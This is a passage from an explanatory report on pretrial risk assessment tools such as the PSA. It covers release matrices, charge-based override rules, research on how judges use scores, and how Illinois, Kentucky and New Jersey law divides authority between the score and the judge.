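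A committee can spend weeks on a question that a judge would otherwise settle in five minutes, and it can include a defence lawyer, which many first hearings lack. Anyone can also read a published matrix and object to it, whereas a judge's private threshold is hard to discover. But the committee has to choose without hearing about the alleged offence or the defendant's life, and voters may not know that it made a choice. A Utah legislator argued to the public radio station KUER that deciding who gets out is a public safety policy, and that the courts were making it without the legislature.

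*Pretrial*, guidance from the U.S. Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, calls for local stakeholders to agree on a matrix. It also advises officials to count how many defendants fall into each cell, so they know how much supervision they will need, and to track how often those defendants succeed. If judges often depart from the matrix, the bureau sees this as a sign that stakeholders don't agree or that the matrix needs adjusting.

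### Charges that change the recommendation

The current charge counts only toward the violence flag, so a 30-year-old with a clean record who is charged with murder gets the lowest possible scores. In most matrices, the grid alone would place that person at the lightest level of release. To avoid such results, many officials add rules that raise the level for certain charges or for the violence flag.

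In New Orleans, the flag adds one level. In Tuolumne County, staff may raise the lower levels by one for a serious or violent charge, regardless of the scores. Utah has two lists of offences, which the Utah Courts' *A Guide to Manually Calculating a Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2018) explains with examples. A charge on the "Step Up" list moves a defendant from PRL1 to PRL2. A charge on the "Hold or Max" list moves a defendant from release on recognizance straight to PRL5.

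The threshold argument is one defence of such rules. If a man accused of strangling his partner offends again, the harm may be much greater than that of a theft, so M is higher and the acceptable risk is lower. But this works only if the current charge is a good guide to what he would do next. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, warn that serious charges do not necessarily mean a greater risk of misconduct, and that judges may mistake a policy choice for a measurement of risk. Some official documents encourage this mistake. The Utah Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix*, a table of conditions for Davis County, attributes the extra supervision for listed offences to the PSA itself, although the PSA's formula contains no such rule.

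Lum and colleagues studied the effects of these rules in San Francisco in 2016 and 2017, using records from the public defender's office, where Boudin worked. San Francisco staff checked the charges before looking at the grid. Murder, robbery, felony domestic violence and several other charges led directly to "Release Not Recommended", as did extradition or a violence flag with a violent charge. Staff used the grid for everyone else and raised the result by one level for charges such as arson or misdemeanor stalking, or for a violence flag with a nonviolent charge.

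The charges came from the police because staff had to produce a recommendation within about 24 hours of booking, and the district attorney usually took about 48 hours to decide what to file. Lum and colleagues reproduced the rules in software and ran them twice, once with the booking charges and once with only the charges that ended in conviction. The share of cases with an automatic recommendation against release fell from 29.4 to 8.7 percent. In 27.4 percent of cases, charges that never led to a conviction had made the recommendation stricter.

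Some of those charges were well founded, since prosecutors drop some true charges in plea deals. But the result shows how much the recommendation depended on which charge an officer chose, and an officer who wanted someone held could in principle book them on a more serious charge. Unproven charges triggered an automatic recommendation against release more often for Black defendants (24.5 percent) than for others (18.1 percent). But the final recommendation became stricter about equally often in both groups, because more of the Black defendants were already at or near the strictest level.

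According to Skog and Lacoe, San Francisco's rules first listed 12 groups of offences, and by July 2019 officials had added seven more, six of them gun charges.

New Jersey relies on charges even more. In the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), staff work through twelve steps and don't reach the grid until the ninth. Before that, a defendant can get a recommendation against release for a listed charge, a 6 on either scale, a violence flag combined with a violent charge, or two earlier arrests with charges still pending at the time of the new offence. After the grid, two more steps raise the level for other listed charges. The last step lowers the recommendation if the law does not permit detention for the offence.

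Many of these rules began with complaints from prosecutors. In April 2017 the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General (2017) asked the courts to recommend against release in certain gun cases regardless of the PSA scores. It described two cases in which judges had followed recommendations to release the defendant. One man, who had allegedly pointed a handgun at his stepdaughter's boyfriend, scored 2 for risk of missing court and 3 for risk of a new arrest, and was released with monthly reporting. Another, who had allegedly carried a handgun loaded with hollow-point bullets, had the lowest possible scores and was released on recognizance. Prosecutors had not sought detention in either case, and the office said the low scores and release recommendations made detention hard to obtain in practice.

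The state's Supreme Court soon agreed to much of the request. New Jersey Courts announced in *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes* that 13 weapons offences would now bring a recommendation against release, and others would bring closer monitoring. The administrative office had first held talks with the attorney general's and public defender's offices, and the Arnold Foundation had analysed the proposal. The legislature then passed a law requiring pretrial staff to recommend no release for specified gun crimes, as Grant (2022) explains in *Criminal Justice Reform*, a directive to the state's judges.

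Both men would have the same scores under the 2024 rules as they did in 2017. The man who allegedly pointed the gun would get a recommendation against release at the fourth step, before anyone looked at his scores. The man with the hollow-point bullets would move up one level, to a single phone call a month.

### Detention and money bail

The PSA's sponsors now oppose much of this. Early users of the PSA had a "decision-making framework" that could combine scores and charges into a recommendation to detain. In 2018 Arnold Ventures replaced it with a matrix for judges to use only after they have decided to release someone. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* asks courts still using the old framework to switch to the matrix. It advises that a matrix should never recommend detention or money bail, and should not raise the level automatically because of the charge.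 It also warns against colouring cells red or orange, since this can alarm judges about people most of whom will succeed.

The main objection to recommending detention is that the law allows it only in limited circumstances and after a proper hearing, so a pair of scores cannot justify it. The sponsors argue that money bail keeps poor people in jail and that research has not shown it to improve court attendance or public safety.

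Their position on charges is less clear. The guide to the matrix still lets a committee advise judges to consider the highest level for certain violent charges, whatever the scores. Lum and colleagues regard this as the successor to the old automatic rules. But the judge now has to decide whether the advice fits the case, and the guide warns committees to keep such exceptions few. By contrast, the sample matrix in the Justice Department's guidance, from Mesa County, Colorado, uses the seriousness of the charge as one axis of the grid and presumes detention for some violent felonies.

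The Calaveras, Tuolumne and San Luis Obispo matrices include neither detention nor money bail, but several others have included one or both. San Francisco's framework still included "Release Not Recommended" when Skog and Lacoe studied it, and 36 percent of the released defendants in their sample had received that recommendation. Utah's highest level calls for a hold without bail where the law permits it and possible money bail otherwise. The highest level in New Orleans is milder because it calls for a detention hearing, where the defendant can contest detention.

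In June 2021, Alsdorf and Ireland presented the sponsors' guidance to Dane County in *Best Practices in Pretrial*. They urged the county to replace its framework, which had recommended cash bail, with a release conditions matrix.

New Jersey has continued to add charges that lead to a recommendation against release regardless of the defendant's scores. The state created the offence of home invasion burglary in October 2024 and had added it to these charges by the end of November.

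## What is left for the judge to decide

By the time a judge sees the 21-year-old shoplifter, staff have scored her risk of missing court as 4 and her risk of a new arrest as 5, and a committee has chosen the recommendation for people with those scores. The judge still has at least six tasks that neither the formula nor the matrix can do.

### The work outside the formula

The judge has to apply the legal standard, which is rarely the same as what the instrument measures. The shoplifting defendant's new-arrest score is 5. In the data behind the PSA, 48 percent of people with that score were arrested again, but that figure counts arrests of every kind. A California judge could not use it to deny her bail, because the state constitution allows that only for certain felonies, and shoplifting is not one of them. In New York City, the law lets judges consider only whether she will return to court,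 so a judge there should not use the new-arrest score at all.

Even a score for the risk of missing court covers only some of what a bail statute tells judges to consider. The assessment form that New York City judges used until 2019 had a note listing the defendant's mental condition, the weight of the evidence and the possible sentence as factors in the statute that the assessment left out. The note appears in a sample form in ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021).

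The judge also has private information, meaning what the judge can see but the instrument does not use. Judges who spoke to DeMichele and colleagues in three courts that use the PSA kept bringing up domestic violence. They wanted the police report, the victim's statement, any history of abuse and an assessment of how likely the violence was to become lethal. Two men with the same record, each accused of hitting his partner, get the same score even if one has moved in with his brother in another town and the other has texted the victim that she will regret calling the police. Omitted facts can also favour release. One judge said that people who keep returning to court on public nuisance charges score as very high risk, and that she was inclined to override the recommendations against releasing them.

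When lawyers are present, the judge has to hear them. The shoplifter's public defender might say that the prosecutor is about to drop her older case, which counted for three points on the new-arrest scale, and the prosecutor can confirm or deny it on the spot. Lawyers can also sway a judge in less useful ways. After interviewing 21 New York City judges, nine prosecutors and five defence lawyers, ideas42 concluded that the prosecutor's request probably anchors the judge's decision. Judges may feel they need reasons to depart from the request but not to follow it. That conclusion rests partly on general psychological research, and ideas42 did not measure the effect in court.

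In the four Utah counties described in *Triage Score*, the judge made the first release decision online, without a hearing. The file contained the charges, a paragraph or two sworn by the arresting officer and, in some cases, the PSA. The judge could also look up the arrested person's criminal history.

A release matrix sets its thresholds for people in general, so the judge has to decide how much risk to tolerate from this particular defendant. If a new arrest is four times as bad as a spell in jail, jail is justified only when the chance of a new arrest is above 25 percent. But if a shoplifter is the only carer for a small child, jailing her might do twice the usual harm, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent. Judges don't seem to think in these terms. When ideas42 asked how likely a defendant should be to return before getting release on recognizance, one judge replied, "I have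 never thought about it that way." The interviews suggested that judges form an impression from the papers, the defendant's appearance and who has come to court, then use the hearing to collect reasons for or against it.

The judge should also be able to give those reasons aloud. "You scored a 5" is a poor reason, because it applies to everyone with a 5 and the shoplifter can't answer it. A better one is "You missed court last year and you already have a case open," which is at least about her and gives her lawyer something to respond to. In the four city courts that Esthappan studied, judges cited scores selectively, to justify harsh decisions that eased the pressures of heavy caseloads, conflicting legal duties and public scrutiny. A judge who mentions the score only when it supports bail may have made the decision without it.

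Finally, the judge has to choose conditions that would help, and that depends on why the shoplifter missed court. The PSA gives her the same two points whatever the reason. If she had no way to get there, a bus pass would do more for her than a curfew. If she forgot, a text message might be enough. If she was avoiding the court on purpose, neither a bus pass nor a text message would work.

### Risk and response

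A risk score estimates how likely misconduct is if the court releases someone and does nothing more. (This is only roughly true of the PSA, since some of the people in its original data had presumably paid bail or been under supervision.) To choose between release and bail, the judge also needs to know how much bail would change that likelihood, which the score does not estimate.

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin, Greiner and Halen make this point by asking what each defendant would do under either decision. A defendant might or might not be arrested again if released on recognizance, and might or might not be if given cash bail, so there are four types of defendant.

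| Type | After release on recognizance | After cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

Bail prevents a new arrest only in the cases classed as preventable. Safe people would not be arrested again even without it. In backlash cases it does harm, for instance when someone loses a job because of a week in jail and later steals. "Hopeless" is an unkind name for people who would be arrested again despite bail, and some of them might respond to something else, such as drug treatment.

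A risk score does not distinguish preventable defendants from hopeless ones, because both types get arrested after release. Two defendants can therefore have the same score and need different decisions. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a 40 percent chance of a new arrest if released, and we know how 100 people like Ann and 100 like Ben would divide among the types.

| | 100 people like Ann | 100 people like Ben |
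|---|---|---|
| Safe | 55 | 50 |
| Preventable | 35 | 10 |
| Backlash | 5 | 10 |
| Hopeless | 5 | 30 |
| New arrests after release | 40 | 40 |
| New arrests after cash bail | 10 | 40 |

Setting bail for everyone like Ann would prevent 35 arrests and cause 5, so the total would fall by 30. Setting it for everyone like Ben would prevent 10 and cause 10, so the total would not change.

If a new arrest is four times as bad as the restriction (M = 4D), the threshold is 25 percent, assuming the restriction always prevents a new arrest. On that assumption, a court should restrict both Ann and Ben. Without it, the court has to compare the average loss from release (the risk after release times M) with the average loss from bail (D plus the risk after bail times M). Bail is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than D/M, or 25 percentage points. The judge should set bail for Ann, because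 it lowers her risk by 30 points, and release Ben, because it doesn't lower his.

*Triage Score* also lets officials count regret as a loss. Neither a safe person nor a preventable person is arrested if the judge sets bail, but the safe person didn't need it, and officials may want to count that as an extra loss. Of the 100 people like Ann, 60 would have stayed out of trouble if released. If setting bail for any of them adds a loss of half of D, the average loss from bail rises from 1.4D to 1.7D. The loss from release is still 1.6D, so now the judge should release Ann too. Officials can also add a loss for regret over releasing preventable people, who would have avoided arrest under bail.

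Nobody can tell which type a given defendant is, because a judge makes only one decision and nobody sees what would have followed the other. But the calculation for Ann doesn't require knowing the types. If the 100 people like her were instead 60 safe, 30 preventable, 0 backlash and 10 hopeless, 40 would still be arrested if released and 10 if given bail, and every sum above would be the same. Imai and colleagues prove more generally that, as long as the losses from the actual outcome and the imagined one add together, researchers can compare policies using only how often people are arrested after each decision.

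Estimating those rates is the hard part because judges set bail for people who worry them, so a plain comparison of bailed and released defendants would be misleading. The researchers therefore used data from a trial in Utah, where they could read the same files as the judges and adjust for what was in them. They did not build a triage score for any court, and someone would still have to choose the size of each loss. More options would also complicate matters by increasing the number of types. Judges in Utah could order release on recognizance, low bail, high bail or detention without bail, and these four options make sixteen types.

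For some groups, there is evidence on how defendants respond to money bail. In Albright's study of automatic release in Kentucky, 12 percent of the people who would have come to court under money bail would have missed court without it (the "preventable" group in triage scoring), and 88 percent would have come either way (the "safe" group). Anyone deciding whether money bail is justified needs a figure like this, and the PSA printout does not include one.

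### Whether a prediction can be lifted out

Supporters of risk instruments often assume that prediction can be separated from the rest of the judge's work. On this view, the instrument forecasts risk better than the judge would, and the judge weighs that forecast against liberty and other considerations just as before. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this assumption directly.

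A score can change a decision in two ways. It may alter how risky the defendant seems, which is its purpose, or how much weight risk gets in the decision. Simply comparing decisions made with and without a score can't separate these effects. Asking people for a prediction before each decision wouldn't separate them either, because the question itself would make people think about risk.

Green and Chen avoided this problem by having some people estimate risk and others make decisions. They recruited 2,140 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About half, 1,040, read short profiles of felony defendants, and the rest judged applications for government home improvement loans. Three-quarters of each group made decisions (release or detain, approve or reject), while a quarter estimated risk in percent. Only some of the decision-makers and some of the estimators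 saw a computer's risk estimate, which was a percentage with no recommendation attached. The pretrial version was about as accurate as real instruments, with an AUC of 0.67. For each defendant, Green and Chen used the average of the participants' estimates as the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

The score improved the participants' predictions and made their decisions depend more heavily on risk. Each 10-point rise in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 percent, and raised it by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60 percent. Overall, the detention rate fell slightly, from 44.5 to 42.1 percent.

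The fall was larger for white defendants. Using simulations, Green and Chen estimated that the gap between Black and white detention rates would have been 5.6 percentage points if the score had changed only participants' predictions. The gap was 7.5 points because the score also changed how participants weighed risk.

For loans, seeing the score lowered participants' average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent. That change alone would have reduced the rejection rate from about 22 to 15 percent in the simulations. Instead, the rate rose to about 23 percent because participants had also become less willing to accept any given level of risk.

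Participants who saw a score relied on risk more than those who didn't, but they didn't seem to notice. They expressed less support than the other participants for basing decisions on risk.

One technical reason to doubt the pretrial result is that people who see the same number will probably make more similar predictions of risk. The average prediction then becomes a better guide to each decision-maker's own prediction, so decisions would follow the average more closely even if nobody had changed how they weighed risk. The loan result is harder to explain this way, because rejection became more likely at every level of perceived risk.

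The bigger limitation is that the participants were laypeople who heard no lawyers and faced no consequences if a defendant they released did something terrible. Green and Chen reply that judges show many of the same biases as everyone else, and they cite an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced hypothetical defendants. Seeing a risk score made those judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. So a score can change judges' decisions, but that experiment could not show whether it changed their estimates of risk or their priorities.

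The experiments show that the separation is an assumption, and that it failed in both settings where Green and Chen tested it. They don't prove that a pretrial judge would react like the participants. Based on an earlier experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen proposed that researchers evaluate the human decisions that result from an instrument, not only the accuracy of its predictions.

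### How judges read scores and explanations

Most evidence from actual judges is about what they say they do. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting judges to think aloud over Zoom while deciding invented cases. All eight worked in districts that use the PSA and had between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench. They completed an average of 4.4 cases each in interviews of about an hour.

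The judges usually looked first at the charge and whether violence was involved. They then scanned the nine facts for anything unusual and read the recommendation, paying less attention to the scores. "I kind of pretty much disregarded the risk scores," one said. Another called the PSA "totally not valid" for domestic violence, and a third said that people accused of sexual offences would probably be held on high bond despite a recommendation for release.

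Yet the same group described deferring to the instrument. One judge would accept a score of 1 or 6 and look into the details only for scores in between. Another followed the matrix for consistency when it differed only slightly from their own view. A third believed that judges had been asked to go along with the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate the PSA. But one of the researchers, who had attended the training, remembered the trainers telling judges that the decision was still theirs, but that nobody could evaluate the PSA if they never followed it.

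Some judges also misunderstood the score. One objected to a new-arrest score of 2 for a young man with no record, apparently unaware that being 22 or younger is worth two points by itself.

The study's main purpose was to test a remedy for this kind of confusion. After each decision, the researchers showed the judge a counterfactual explanation, which lists small changes to the defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation. In the shoplifter's case, the explanation would be that she would have received a lighter recommendation without the pending charge. A judge can learn from such an explanation that the case is close to a threshold, or that the whole recommendation depends on one doubtful fact.

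The explanations didn't work. Judges took the hypothetical changes for real ones and began deciding as if the defendant were different. When an explanation listed changes in both directions, one judge asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" The researchers gave the last four judges a live presentation on how to use the explanations. Those judges could describe the explanations correctly beforehand but made the same mistake when given a case. When judges did understand the explanations, they ignored them because nothing about the actual defendant had changed.

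Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is responsible. Lawyers learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not what a formula would have produced for someone with a different record. The judges were partly right, since they must decide about the actual defendant, but they missed what the explanation could tell them about the recommendation. Only one judge saw a use for it. If a single fact moved the recommendation several levels, that judge would question the formula and might ask the lawyers about that fact at a hearing. With only eight judges, the study can't rule out that a better design would help.

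Others have tried changing how the result is presented. When New York City replaced its assessment in 2020, ideas42 helped redesign the form. The new form shows how many people return to court instead of how many don't, and uses counts instead of percentages, so a judge reads that 87 out of 100 people with this score return for every court date. ideas42 cites research in which only 10 percent of doctors could work out what a positive cancer test meant from percentages, while nearly half could from counts. The recommendation went at the bottom of the page because many judges flip through the packet from the lower right corner.

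These ideas are sensible, but the first two made no detectable difference in an experiment by Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*. They gave 246 people who work in pretrial courts written cases that stated the chance of success or of failure, as a percentage or a count, for a low-risk or high-risk defendant who was Black or white. Neither the wording nor the number format affected whether participants recommended release with or without conditions, though an experiment of this size could have missed a small effect.

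Participants recommended conditions more often for high-risk white defendants than for low-risk ones, but showed no such difference for Black defendants. If courts behave the same way, a low score will help a white defendant more than a Black one, even if the instrument predicts well for both groups.

Another possible change is to show the uncertainty in a forecast. Rodriguez and colleagues were concerned that a single percentage makes a forecast look more certain than it is. They sent a case to 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers across the United States. Some saw one figure (30, 40 or 50 percent) and others saw a range of 30 to 50 percent. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* reports that the format had no effect on decisions. Participants either interpreted the figure in their own way or made up their own criteria for risk, which may explain the result. Someone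 who interprets "40 percent" as "fairly risky" might interpret "30 to 50 percent" the same way.

Neither experiment on format compared people who saw a score with people who didn't, so the results don't contradict Green and Chen's. A score in any format could change how much people worry about risk.

### Whether the number crowds out the rest

The best defence of the instruments is that they put predictions in writing, where errors can be shown. Judges were already predicting without them, often without being aware of it, as DeMichele and colleagues point out. A defence lawyer can't check a judge's hunch for errors, but if the printout lists a conviction that belongs to another person with the same name, the lawyer can say so and ask for a new score.

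An estimate can also push a judge towards release. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that it was hard to accept releasing someone charged with felony burglary, even though data from a million cases suggested little risk. Another said that before the PSA, her court had considered defendants' jobs and ties to the community, which counted against the city's 2,500 homeless people. The PSA leaves out both factors, which was an advantage for them. Green and Chen's experiment also offers some support, since participants who saw a score predicted better and detained slightly fewer people.

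A risk score can lead judges to give less weight to the harms of detention. The printout gives a figure for the chance of a new arrest but none for a lost job, a child in foster care or the difficulty of preparing a defence from a cell. Green and Chen call this shift in judges' priorities a change in public policy without democratic debate. It would also be hard to detect, because judges would probably deny it, as the participants in Green and Chen's study did.

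Judges told Yacoby and colleagues that they look past the score to the charge and the victim. If anything is crowding out the defendant's job and family, it may therefore be the alleged offence rather than the score, as it could have been before scores existed. But people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately, and judges have a motive to play down a formula's influence on their work. Crowding out is a plausible danger, but nobody has yet measured it in a real pretrial court.

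One response would be to assign numbers to the missing considerations too. A triage score does this when it counts bail that achieved nothing as a loss. But officials would then have to decide in advance how much weight to give unnecessary jail, as they already do implicitly when they fill in a matrix. In *Triage Score* the weight can depend on the defendant's characteristics, so it could be greater for someone with a child at home, if the file mentioned the child. The older remedy is a lawyer who can tell the judge that the shoplifter will lose her job if she isn't at work on Monday. The Utah counties did not have a lawyer present when judges made these decisions from the file.

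## How the law divides authority between the score and the judge

State law largely determines how much attention a judge must pay to the score. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, sorts the possible arrangements into four levels, from least to most reliant on an algorithm.

| Step | What the judge receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No score | Facts and arguments only | An Illinois court that chooses not to use an instrument |
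| Score only | An estimate of risk, without advice | Kentucky before June 2011, when officers could mention the risk level |
| Score with recommendation | An estimate of risk and a proposed action | Kentucky since June 2011, New Jersey since 2017 |
| Automatic rule | Nothing, because the rule settles the case | Minor charges with low scores in Kentucky's Administrative Release program |

The third step covers very different laws. A judge who disagrees with a recommendation may be free to ignore it, or may have to give written reasons that a higher court can read. Laws can also treat release and detention differently. Illinois, for instance, forbids judges to detain someone based on a score alone but has no such ban on releasing someone because of a low score.

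### A score the judge may consult

Risk assessment tools are optional in Illinois. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Determining the amount of bail and conditions of release*, a court "may use a regularly validated risk assessment tool" to help it choose release conditions. The state's Supreme Court may establish a single statewide tool but doesn't have to, according to Counsel Stack's *Statewide risk-assessment tool* (2026).

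Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Denial of pretrial release*, detention decisions "must be individualized", and risk tools "may not be used as the sole basis to deny pretrial release". The legislature last amended this section in August 2025, and the section still contained the rule in July 2026.

On its own, the rule forbids little, since a judge could comply by citing a new-arrest score of 6 and one other reason. The rest of the section is far more demanding, because it requires prosecutors to file a petition and prove three things by clear and convincing evidence: that the evidence of a listed offence is strong, that the defendant poses "a real and present threat" to someone's safety, and that no release conditions could deal with the threat. Proof of the threat must rest on the specific facts of the case. A new-arrest score from the PSA can't provide those facts, because the current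 charge doesn't affect it.

Illinois judges can also detain people charged with most felonies if they are highly likely to flee on purpose to avoid prosecution. Here too, the score does not separate deliberate flight from other missed court dates. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, quote an interviewee who contrasted a defendant running away to Mexico with a homeless one who has no calendar or phone. If they miss court, the data behind the PSA counts both as failures, though only the first is fleeing.

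An Illinois judge who orders detention must explain in writing why milder conditions would not be enough. The same section of the law does not require a judge who refuses to detain someone to give written reasons. The Illinois General Assembly bill *HB5249* (February 2026) would require them for refusals too. It would also have a state board collect the name of each judge who hears detention petitions and the number of petitions that judge grants and denies.

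Some critics think Illinois uses scores too little. In a law journal note, Burns argues that the state should require risk instruments and give judges more discretion. The two proposals are compatible because Burns objects that the law relies too heavily on categories.

### An order to release, with a way out

Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after the number of people behind bars had risen sharply for a decade. Under the law, if a defendant poses a low risk, the court "shall order the defendant released" on recognizance or unsecured bail. If the risk is moderate, the court must do the same but also consider conditions such as GPS monitoring, drug tests or closer supervision.

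The statute's "shall" requires release only for people who are unlikely to flee, miss court or endanger others, and the statute does not define these risks by a score. A judge who believes that a low-scoring defendant will flee can therefore set money bail without breaking the law.

The 2011 wording of this section, in Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options*, did not mention the risk assessment. A 2014 version on Justia adds that the court "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment" along with other factors. FindLaw's copy, current to January 2025, contains both the duty to release and the duty to consider the assessment. A January 2026 bill in the Kentucky Legislature printed the sentence about considering the assessment as existing law and proposed to delete it. The same bill would require regular checks that the instrument predicts accurately for every racial group, so its sponsors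 were not trying to abolish risk scores.

Kentucky's court practice changed before the wording of its law did. According to Albright, officers had to report the risk level to the judge from June 2011, and the law's preference for release worked as a recommendation against money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. Judges could override it by giving the officer a reason over the phone, even just a couple of words such as "flight risk," and they often did.

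The recommendation was much more lenient than the judges had been. About 90 percent of cases had a low or moderate score, but before the law only 32 percent of defendants had avoided money bail. Albright calculates that recommending release without money bail for scores below 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, but the state recommended it for scores below 14. The formula was the same before and after the law, so the higher cutoff reflected a view about how many people should have to pay, and the legislature gave judges that view as advice.

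The law also gives people who can't pay money bail a credit of $100 for each day or part of a day they spend in jail, so someone held on $500 bail should be out by the fifth day. The credit does not apply to people convicted of certain serious crimes, or to defendants whom the judge finds dangerous or likely to flee. A judge who refuses release under the credit rule must give the reasons in a written order, which is more than the phone call requires.

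### A duty to explain

In New Jersey, a judge whose order departs from the recommendation "shall provide an explanation in the document that authorizes the eligible defendant's release". The wording is the same in Justia's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021) and in a copy that LegalFix published in April 2025.

The duty to explain a departure in writing is enforceable. In *State v. Baker* (2017), the New Jersey Supreme Court sent a case back because the judge had departed from a recommendation to detain without giving written reasons. The court did not rule that the departure itself was wrong.

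Because the explanation goes into the release document, judges who release someone against advice have to do the extra writing. This is in tension with the rest of the state's bail law, which favours release. To have someone detained, prosecutors must request it and prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions would be enough. The law presumes detention only if the judge finds probable cause for murder or for a crime that carries a life sentence.

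Until 2018, a court rule made detention easier by providing that a recommendation against release "may constitute sufficient evidence upon which the court may order pretrial detention". The committee that proposed the rule advised the state's Supreme Court and wanted to avoid lengthy hearings. Most of its members favoured presuming detention for more crimes, but only the legislature could do that, so the committee proposed this rule about evidence instead, over the objections of the public defender and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

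Under New Jersey's framework, a charge of first-degree robbery brings a recommendation against release whatever the defendant's risk scores. Hassan Travis faced that charge after someone robbed a man of $25 in Newark in November 2016 and shot at him three times. Fingerprints on the victim's car matched Travis, and the victim picked out his photograph. Travis, who had a job and no convictions, turned himself in. He received the lowest possible PSA score, 1, both for missing court and for a new arrest. The trial judge detained him, citing the recommendation among several reasons, and an appeals court agreed that the recommendation had overcome the presumption of release.

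In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), which decided Travis's appeal together with another, the New Jersey Supreme Court rewrote the rule. It held that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot by itself justify detention, except for crimes where the statute already presumes it. Otherwise the court's own framework would have created presumptions of detention that the legislature had not enacted. Travis had since pleaded guilty to a lesser robbery charge, and the justices did not decide whether the judge had been right to hold him, though they called his case a close one.

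Under the ruling, judges must still consider recommendations and "may rely heavily" on them. Prosecutors had asked to keep the old standard for recommendations based on high scores, but the justices refused because a single rule would be easier to apply. They did not decide whether very high scores could ever be enough on their own to justify detention. They also let anyone already in jail ask for a new hearing if the detention order had relied solely on a charge-based recommendation, but the order stood if the judge had given any other reason.

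The other appeal concerned Jonathan Mercedes, whom prosecutors had charged with a road-rage shooting and, in a separate case, with dealing heroin. When staff scored the heroin case, they counted the shooting charges as a pending case, which raised his score for missing court from 4 to 5 and his new-arrest score from 4 to 6. The trial judge doubted that the shooting charges should count, because the police had arrested Mercedes for both matters on the same day and he had never been out on release for the shooting. The justices agreed that counting them was a mistake under the PSA's definitions.

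But the justices also thought the judge had overlooked facts that the PSA counts only crudely. Mercedes had missed court eight times between 2010 and 2014. The PSA adds one point for missing court more than two years ago, however many times it happened, but the justices saw a "troublesome pattern" that the judge should have weighed. The judge had also treated two drug convictions as one because Mercedes was sentenced for both on the same day. The PSA adds no extra point for a second nonviolent felony either, but the justices said that two separate convictions might matter to the judge's overall assessment. They sent the case back for a new decision.

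Justice Barry Albin agreed with the ruling but noted that the framework still recommended detention for first-degree robbery, even though the statute presumes release for that charge. A judge who followed the statute would therefore have to explain the decision. Albin hoped the court would reconsider the framework, but the legislature has since required recommendations against release for certain gun charges.

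In 2017, the reform's first year, New Jersey judges held 14,016 detention hearings and ordered detention in 57 percent of them. The 8,043 people detained were about 18 percent of the defendants charged by warrant that year.

### Release without a judge

Kentucky went further for minor cases and removed the judge from the first release decision. Administrative Release began in a few counties in September 2013, and the state's Supreme Court made it mandatory statewide in January 2017. A person leaves jail on recognizance as soon as staff confirm that the case meets three conditions. The arrest must not be for missing court or breaking release conditions. Every charge must be a nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanor from an approved list, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct or driving without insurance. The person's two PSA scores must add up to less than 8. According to Albright's study, about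 21 percent of all cases met the three conditions.

The 21-year-old shoplifter's scores of 4 and 5 total 9, so a Kentucky judge would have to decide her case. Without the pending charge, her total would be 7, and she would be released without a judge reviewing her case. The Supreme Court's order also let local courts extend the program to totals of 8 and 9, according to a summary by the law firm Adams Attorneys, so in some counties she might have been released without a judge's review even with the pending charge.

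Albright measured the effects by comparing eligible with ineligible cases in the same county, before and after the program started there. The ineligible cases show what would probably have happened to the eligible ones without the program. The results cover 99 of the state's 120 counties.

| Outcome for eligible people | Before the program | Effect of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Released on recognizance | 19.8% | Up 50.5 points |
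| Given money bail | 32.9% | Down 20.6 points |
| Out of jail within a day | 76.6% | Up 13.7 points |
| Average time in jail | 48.9 hours | Down 42%, or about 21 hours |
| Missed court | 10.7% | Up 3.3 points |
| Arrested again | 8.4% | Up 0.7 points, not statistically significant |

The effect on new arrests is uncertain, as the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The effect on court dates is clearer, with one more missed date for every 26 days of jail the eligible group avoided. The comparison would be misleading if something else had changed for eligible people at the same time, but Albright found no sign that arrests rose or that police and officers began classifying cases differently. Judges also did not become harsher towards the people whose cases still reached them.

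The effect on recognizance was unusually large. Albright contrasts it with a reform studied by Ouss and Stevenson, which left the decision to officials and raised release on recognizance by only 11 percentage points. Kentucky judges had already been able to release these low-risk people on recognizance but had done so for only a fifth of them.

The judges could, however, tell which defendants were riskier. Albright estimates that the people whom only the program released on recognizance were about twice as likely to miss court as those whom judges would also have released that way, so removing the judge discarded some useful information. But the judges had imposed bail on far more people than needed it. For 93.5 percent of the people spared bail, the change made no difference to whether they came to court.

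California nearly adopted a much broader version. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 10 in August 2018 to abolish money bail and require counties to use a validated risk instrument. A local pretrial agency could have released many people with low or medium scores, including some accused of felonies, before any judge saw them. People with high scores would have stayed in jail until a hearing. Opponents forced a referendum before Senate Bill 10 took effect, and voters rejected the law in November 2020.

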